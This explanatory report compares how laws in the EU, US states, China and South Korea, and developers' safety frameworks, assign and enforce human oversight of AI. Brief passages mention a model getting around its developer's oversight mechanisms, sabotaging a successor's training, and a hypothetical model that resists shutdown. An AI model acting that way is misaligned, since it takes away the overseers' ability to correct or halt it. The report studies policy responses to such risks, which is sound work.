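# Fragmented AI governance and the difficulty of enforcing shared human oversight

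## What is human oversight of AI, and what would a shared framework for it require?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to understand what an AI system is doing, to intervene, and to stop it. Legislatures have begun to write it into law, AI companies promise it in their policies, and heads of government endorse it in joint statements. In September 2026, leaders including the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada and Singapore signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That sentence is easy to sign because it does not specify who has to do what, who may check, or what happens if nobody does it.

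*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists national and local governments, standards bodies, non-profits, international organisations and firms among the bodies now making rules for AI. The result is fragmentation, in which several bodies make rules for the same activity and the rules differ in content, scope or force. Political scientists have a related term, "regime complex", for overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none of them above the others. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), it is now the standard description of AI governance. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a United Nations count from 2024 in which only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. He adds that a few private companies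 make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI (the most capable models), including what to build, what safeguards to use and when to release it.

### Two things that go by the same name

People use "human oversight" for two activities that have little in common in practice. One is oversight of decisions, in which a person supervises what a system does in a particular job. The other is oversight of development, in which people keep control over how a company trains, tests, uses and releases a frontier model.

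*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight of decisions. One or more people deliberately monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. This oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. One of the paper's examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct the tool's report on one patient before anyone acts on it. A system designer can retrain the tool if its accuracy drifts over many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining after patients report problems, but neither can help the patient currently being treated.

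An overseer's power depends on whether the system waits for them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human to a gate or a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until the person approves, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". With a switch, the system acts by default and the person, now "on the loop", can veto or change what it does. A car can use both. The driver has to confirm each lane change (a gate), while the car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). Emergency braking is too fast for either, though someone can set the brakes' sensitivity in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes people "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate results. People over the loop see harm to an individual late, whereas a person who must approve every decision tends to start rubber-stamping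 as the volume grows. Baum and Laux stress that the right position is not enough for what they call human oversight in the legal sense, which also requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively.

Oversight of development concerns whether someone can halt a training run, whether a bad test result can delay a release, and who decides what the model may access inside the company, rather than decisions about a particular patient or loan applicant. The least familiar part is oversight of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes developers running models in-house with fewer safeguards than customers get, sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Those models can also have permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as editing experimental code or launching training runs. Users, researchers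 and journalists soon report what a released model does, but internal use produces no such reports.

Proposals for this kind of oversight therefore look like corporate governance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends an internal team to supervise in-house use and a separate board, possibly of outside experts, to make the final decision. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers promised shutdown mechanisms that also work "during training and internal use".

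Either kind of oversight can exist without the other. A hospital might check every scan carefully while the developer of the underlying model no longer knows what its own staff are doing with it. A developer might closely supervise its staff's use of a model, then sell it to a bank that lets it refuse loans without human review. Still, oversight of decisions depends on what the developer knows. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a firm building a product on someone else's model must help its users interpret outputs and spot failures, but that EU law does not make the model's developer disclose enough for the firm to do this well. A shared framework would have to specify which kind of oversight it covers, or that it covers both, because otherwise two signatories could each comply by doing something different.

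### The kinds of rule

Societies use more than statutes to govern risky activities. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, looked at how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions and found that each regime may combine statutory rules with professional norms, standards and non-binding commitments. Five kinds of rule matter for AI oversight.

| Kind of rule | Who can make it | Whom it binds |
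|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The people and companies it covers, sometimes including foreign firms that sell into the country |
| Technical standard (how to make, test or manage something) | A standards body | Nobody by itself; a statute or contract can give it force |
| Safety framework (which capabilities trigger which safeguards) | An AI developer | The developer, which can also rewrite it |
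| Voluntary commitment | Companies, states or both | The signatories, though no court or regulator can enforce it as such |
| Treaty | States | The states that join, which usually need domestic law to bind their companies |

In practice, governance mixes statutes, technical standards and voluntary codes. The EU's AI Act is a statute, but it leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A European committee drawn largely from industry is drafting those standards. For general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), the Act relies on a voluntary code of practice. When Gardhouse and colleagues were writing, 24 developers had signed it and Meta had refused.

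Rules also differ in more than whether they are binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard work in international relations, separates three properties, each of which can be high or low regardless of the others. Obligation means that the rule is legally binding. Precision means that it defines the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply it and to settle disputes. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. American antitrust law is vague, but courts with strong powers interpret it, and Abbott and colleagues rank that combination close to the hardest form of law. A declaration with no legal force could, as they note, have exactly the same content as a binding treaty,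 so the text of an oversight promise reveals little about its force.

They do not claim that harder arrangements are better, because states that still dispute the norms and guard their autonomy may be able to accept only softer ones.

### From duty to consequence

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out whether anyone complies. An enforceable oversight rule needs five parts: a definition of the duty, evidence that the party meets it, an assessor with access, a body that decides, and a consequence. Most of these ideas are not new. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, visibility for regulators and mechanisms to ensure compliance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) put more weight on the power to correct company practices and on independent third parties who verify developers' claims. Examining each part separately makes it easier to see how identically worded rules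 can diverge.

Jurisdictions can use the same words for different duties. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed which words cluster together in official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. The paper concludes that the three are using the same vocabulary to govern different things. That is probably more than word associations can support. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so some of the gap may be linguistic, and a policy text shows little about what regulators do day to day. Still, the differences are a good reason not to infer agreement from shared words.

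Evidence is what the party has to show. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that explicitly cover a developer's internal use of frontier models. Both laws ask for confidential summaries of the risks, but not the underlying test data. As of January 2026, according to Kwon and Casper, a developer had 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law had an independent mechanism for verifying what companies reported.

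Verification requires an assessor with sufficient access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Two rules that both require "independent evaluation" might therefore produce very different amounts of knowledge.

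*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification as a way to gain confidence that the other side is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, and sets enforcement aside as a separate matter. After an assessor reports a finding, someone still needs the authority to declare a breach. That might be a regulator, a court or, under a safety framework, the developer's own management. Under the EU Act, the company usually makes the first decision, because it classifies its own system before sale. Classification can be hard even for experts, who could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of the 106 AI uses in a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues.

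A shared framework also needs a consequence for breaking its rules, which drafters often leave out. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted mandatory testing, evaluators with sufficient access, and perhaps an international institution to enable verification, but they named no penalty. A US federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request a company's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but according to Kwon and Casper, it has no enforcement mechanism for systems that the company uses only in-house.

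### One agent in three countries

A hypothetical case shows how human oversight can fail across borders. Suppose that in 2029 a Californian start-up sells an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal with limited supervision, to handle college admissions. The agent reads applications, writes to applicants about missing papers and sends out rejections. The start-up built it on a model from a much larger Californian developer and runs it on rented servers in a country with no AI statute. A vocational college in Germany uses it. One week the agent rejects forty qualified people because a translation tool misread their foreign certificates, and nobody at the college stops it.

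The oversight duty comes mainly from EU law. The EU AI Act lists access to vocational training as a high-risk use, and the main obligations for such uses start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act covers the start-up, wherever its offices are, because it sells into the EU. If the college had handed admissions to a contractor abroad, the Act's recital on circumvention, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), suggests that the Act would cover the contractor too, because the output was meant for people in the EU. The company that rents out the servers has no oversight duty because it neither developed the agent nor uses it.

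Even within the EU, the duty varies. The AI Act requires the start-up to design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that it barely obliges the college to put the recommended measures into practice. EU data protection law also applies to the college, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that this law can apply to foreign organisations that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux report that many lawyers read this restriction as requiring a human gate, so a clerk would have to approve each rejection. Under the AI Act, it might be enough for the clerk to have a working stop button.

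The evidence is in at least three places. The college knows what its clerk looked at, the start-up's logs are on the foreign servers, and the model developer has the test results. If the rejections amount to a serious incident, the start-up must report it once it can establish a causal link to its system, but the fault might lie with the model, the translation tool or the settings. Proving which agent acted could also be difficult. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, notes that countries do not yet have agreements to recognise each other's verified agent identities.

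The natural assessor is Germany's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks product compliance. It can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and, under some conditions, see source code. Its inspectors can enter the college, but to enter the server hall they would need help from the start-up or from the host country's government, which has no AI rule of its own to apply.

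The same authority would decide the case against the agent, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the underlying model. If the start-up had trained its own model, the AI Office would handle both. California's frontier law is aimed at large developers, so it would probably cover only the company that made the model, not the start-up.

If the authority finds a breach, it can fine the start-up, order corrections or have the agent withdrawn, and it can ask third parties to cut off online access. These penalties matter to a firm that wants European customers but have little effect on one that is willing to leave, and the agent could go on rejecting applicants elsewhere.

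The examples so far concern oversight of decisions. If the large developer is also using an unreleased version of its model to write training code for the next one, the clerk's stop button in Germany does not affect that work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that European law might. The Act covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and "use" could include a company's staff using its own model. On that reading, the in-house model could come under European law if a few engineers used it in a Munich office, but would not if only their colleagues in San Francisco used it for the same work.

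## How do national laws on human oversight differ?

National laws place the duty of human oversight on different people. The EU's AI Act places it on those who build AI systems for sensitive uses and those who use them. California and New York regulate a few frontier developers, and mostly require them to publish and follow safety rules. China concentrates on services that companies offer to the public. South Korea's duties resemble the EU's, but its maximum fine is about $20,000. A November 2026 study by Digital Policy Alert found four kinds of oversight requirement in 84 laws from 19 jurisdictions.

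### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These rules bind the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the Act, in the version that the European Commission consolidated in July 2026, binds the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

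- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

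These duties require providers only to make oversight possible, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can comply by supplying a working override, even if nobody uses it. The duty on automation bias is particularly hard to define, since a provider can warn about the problem but cannot keep a tired overseer attentive. Article 14 also sets no measure of success, such as the share of errors that an overseer should catch. The problem extends beyond Europe. *Global AI Governance Overview*, a 2025 review of more than 40 regulatory documents, found that it is generally unclear how legal requirements translate into practice.

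Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match would probably do the most damage.

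Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to override the system would arguably lack that authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

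The monitoring duty comes closest to an order to stop. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

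Gardhouse and colleagues complain that the Act barely obliges deployers to carry out the recommended measures, and the text partly supports them. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the measures. But it also requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use, so much of the rule's practical strength depends on how those instructions are written. An inspector can check compliance with "a trained admissions officer must read every proposed rejection" much more easily than with "ensure appropriate human review", which specifies very little.

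### Why these duties do not apply yet

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

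According to the amendment, legislators delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. They thought that applying the duties anyway would have raised costs without good reason and led to uneven enforcement. Their argument is reasonable, because a company cannot easily demonstrate "effective" oversight when nobody has settled how to demonstrate it.

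For some systems, the delay will last longer than the new dates suggest. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that a listed high-risk system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Under the amendment's recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

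This could change the outcome for the German college and its admissions agent. If the start-up had first sold the agent in the EU in November 2027 and had not changed its design, it could still sell the agent in 2029 without meeting Article 14. If the college counted as a public authority, the exemption would end in August 2030. A start-up that regularly rebuilds its agent would lose the exemption much sooner, so the exemption probably benefits mainly older systems that change little.

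The amendment also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, which supports oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy; now they have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, so the change will mainly affect oversight of other systems.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

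A separate part of the Act covers companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, all of them have had to document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Companies have further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

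Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and mitigate risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. None of these duties matches Article 14, and the Act does not name a person inside the company who must understand the model's behaviour and be able to halt it. The EU's code of practice includes loss of human control among the risks that developers should assess and manage.

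Commitment 8 of the code does address who supervises risk inside the company. It asks providers to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is closer to the board-level control recommended in proposals for oversight of development than to giving a clerk a stop button, but the company still chooses who holds these responsibilities.

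Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and seek access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

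Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the substantive rules, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The company has a right to respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments under the voluntary code of practice, so signing the code has some legal consequences.

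The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. This may get information faster than litigation would, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the Office applies the rules.

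The AI Office has gained two other ways to learn about problems. Firms that build on a general-purpose model can now complain about its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The start-up behind the admissions agent could use this channel if the model's developer withheld information that the Act requires. The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems developed by the same corporate group as the model they are built on. The AI Office also supervises the group's own companies when they use such a system. If a developer's in-house use does count as "use" under the Act, the AI Office would probably supervise that too.

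### American federal policy and the two state laws

The United States has no general federal statute that requires private companies to keep humans in control of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, required federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI uses and to stop using systems that fall short of its minimum practices unless an official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover what developers do with their own models, and the developers' promises to the White House are voluntary.

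US states have gone further. Keeping a "human in the loop" has become a core regulatory concept in the workplace, according to an August 2026 essay from the Social Science Research Council that draws on American technology and labour legislation. Unlike those workplace measures, which concern oversight of decisions, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern oversight of AI development.

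SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight mechanisms.

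One of the definitions of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The harm must be very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 thus makes missing oversight part of the definition of a catastrophe, but leaves each developer to decide how to provide oversight. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it does not list the abilities an overseer must have.

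Under the law, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not publish its framework, makes a false statement about it, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The fine is modest, but it makes a company's own promises enforceable. The company can still weaken those promises by changing the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

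New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, while the attorney general brings cases.

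The two laws are similar to each other but differ more from the European one. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, described in a survey of national rules by Schwab and Naidoo's team, found that SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU Act. It also found no duty to report near misses. A developer could therefore have to report an incident under the EU Act but not under SB 53, or the reverse.

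Federal politicians have tried to remove the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous, and to draft a federal law that would override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress or a court blocks it. The threat of federal action may still discourage other states from passing stronger laws.

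### China and South Korea

China has several sets of AI rules, and the main ones concern services for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report the matter. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator. Officials can also require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work.

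China's measures give the state considerable control over a service and require the provider to intervene when something goes wrong. They have little bearing on a frontier developer's internal use, because they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. California's rules on internal use go further, at least on paper.

A different Chinese law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, covers oversight of individual decisions. It lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse a decision that a machine made alone. European data protection law contains a similar right. Since 2022, a narrower rule has required companies that use recommendation algorithms to maintain ways for staff to intervene manually. A December 2025 draft on human-like chatbots would have required a person to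 take over the conversation when a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide.

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also plan for risks, protect users and keep records. Developers of very large models (the threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations) must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

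The penalties are very light compared with the duties the act imposes. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or suspend a violation. A company that lacks proper human supervision faces a fine, of up to 30 million won, only if it ignores such an order. When the act took effect, the government said it would not fine anyone for at least a year.

### What a breach could cost

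The table sets out the main rules. The entries outside the EU reflect the laws as they stood in early 2026.

| Law | Who is bound | Oversight duty | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system; deployers must appoint competent overseers | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
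| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report incidents | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Human oversight of high-impact uses | The agencies themselves | No fine; the agency must stop using the system |
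| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Stop illegal output, correct the model and, for some services, register the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | No amount in the measures, which refer to other laws; regulators can suspend the service |
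| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Explain major decisions and let people refuse solely automated ones | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | 5% of turnover or 50 million yuan |
| South Korea, framework act | Providers of high-impact AI and developers of very large models | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |

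A frontier developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the EU Act, which sets the maximum at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Chapter XII of the Act, the same maximum applies to breaches of the high-risk duties once those duties start. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and South Korea's is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

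The maximum European penalty equals about eleven days of the company's turnover, compared with about 26 minutes in California and about half a minute in South Korea. A Californian court could find several violations in one case, but it would take hundreds to approach the European maximum.

China's place in the ranking depends on which law applies. The generative AI measures set no fine amount. If regulators treated the failure as a serious breach of the personal information law, a fine of 5 percent of turnover would be €1 billion, the highest in the ranking. This assumes that regulators would count worldwide turnover, which the law does not specify. Europe's figure also depends on which law applies, because a breach of the data protection rules on automated decisions can bring a fine of up to 4 percent of turnover, or €800 million here. The largest potential fines for poor human oversight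 may therefore come from privacy laws, which protect individuals from automated decisions but do little about a model that a developer uses to write code.

Maximum fines are also only a rough guide to the pressure on a company, because losing access to the EU or Chinese market would probably hurt a large developer more than any fine in the table. As of December 2026, no EU authority can fine a company for breaching Article 14, whereas California can already act against a developer that breaks its own framework. Differences this large could encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves work to a place with weaker rules, though the EU duties would still bind any company that kept selling there.

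### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models from foreign companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a large market, regional influence or active regulators. France and Canada qualify because, by outside estimates, their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, have not trained a model above California's threshold.

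The team coded provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions tended to appear in strategies and guidance, where their precision has the least legal effect.

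Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's act requires risk assessment for very large models, but the study treats that as a separate area. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that regulators can enforce bans on uses only after harm occurs. For instance, a ban on using AI for fraud gives a regulator no reason to examine a model before someone has used it that way.

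The study, a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, counts provisions, so a detailed statutory duty and a sentence in a national strategy each add one to the total. Weighting provisions by importance would change the binding share. The study's finding about institutions is less sensitive to this problem. Four in five of the bodies in the sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and most of the duties they enforce fall on firms they already supervised, such as online platforms and other businesses that use AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

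Often, therefore, one agency has the expertise about AI and another has the power to punish. A national testing institute might discover that a popular model resists attempts to shut it down. It could publish the result or warn the developer, but to force a change it would have to persuade a regulator to take up the case. That regulator might have authority over the local bank that uses the model but not over the foreign company that trained it.

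Some commentators conclude that these countries should stop trying to regulate frontier development. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that the United States will not accept outside limits on its AI companies and that middle powers would do better to govern how people use the models. The mapping partly supports this, since most of these countries already regulate use. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless think that governments can close many of the domestic gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit. A government could, for example, let an existing evaluation body refer its findings to a regulator that must respond. The EU already has a version of this. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, the office has four months to tell them whether it will, and if not, why.

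## How do AI developers' own oversight rules differ?

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so how strict that law is depends on what each company has chosen to promise. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Under most frameworks, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. The frameworks differ much more in who can stop a release and in what the company may do when a rival goes ahead without safeguards.

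### Thresholds and the people who apply them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher covers models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new ones. Another covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, such as a model inside an AI company that could tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic reaches the last threshold, on automated research, if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change.

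OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. According to Zvi's critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with "high" capability. According to the company's explanation, quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a model with "critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, so the requirement applies even if OpenAI never releases the model.

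The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, covers the other large developers. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and internal use. Meta's framework has strong threat modelling, but the company has not disclosed its thresholds. xAI also has thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

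None of the three Chinese developers in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) has published a safety framework, and neither has France's Mistral. China's rules for public AI services hardly cover development inside a company. Z.ai has some safeguards for internal use, but without a published framework, outsiders cannot know what test result would make it stop.

The table compares the frameworks. Except for Anthropic's, the entries are based mainly on the judgements of the index's reviewers, who saw evidence up to 3 June 2026.

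| Developer | Who can stop a release | Outside review | Room to relax the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required for some reports on its most capable models | Firm duties to delay apply only in two scenarios involving competitors |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, who can override the Safety Advisory Group | Outside testing, partly paid for by OpenAI | It may adjust requirements in response to competitors |
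| Google DeepMind | Unclear whether any body can do so independently of executives | Paid outside testing, but no formal audit | It has in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause |
| Meta | The board has no specified power over release | No mechanism for auditing the framework | It has weakened its commitments to pause |
| xAI | No defined decision-maker | No audit or oversight body | Thresholds do not determine decisions |
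| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |

All of these companies evaluate their own models, even when they also invite outside testers. At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers rivals already create. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

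Anthropic's reports also cover models that it uses only in-house, if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model could be in use for weeks before the public learns of the risk. OpenAI's framework also covers misalignment during internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this a large improvement, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

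Anthropic's written rules for outside review are the most developed. The company must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish anything except confidential details, but they cannot block a release.

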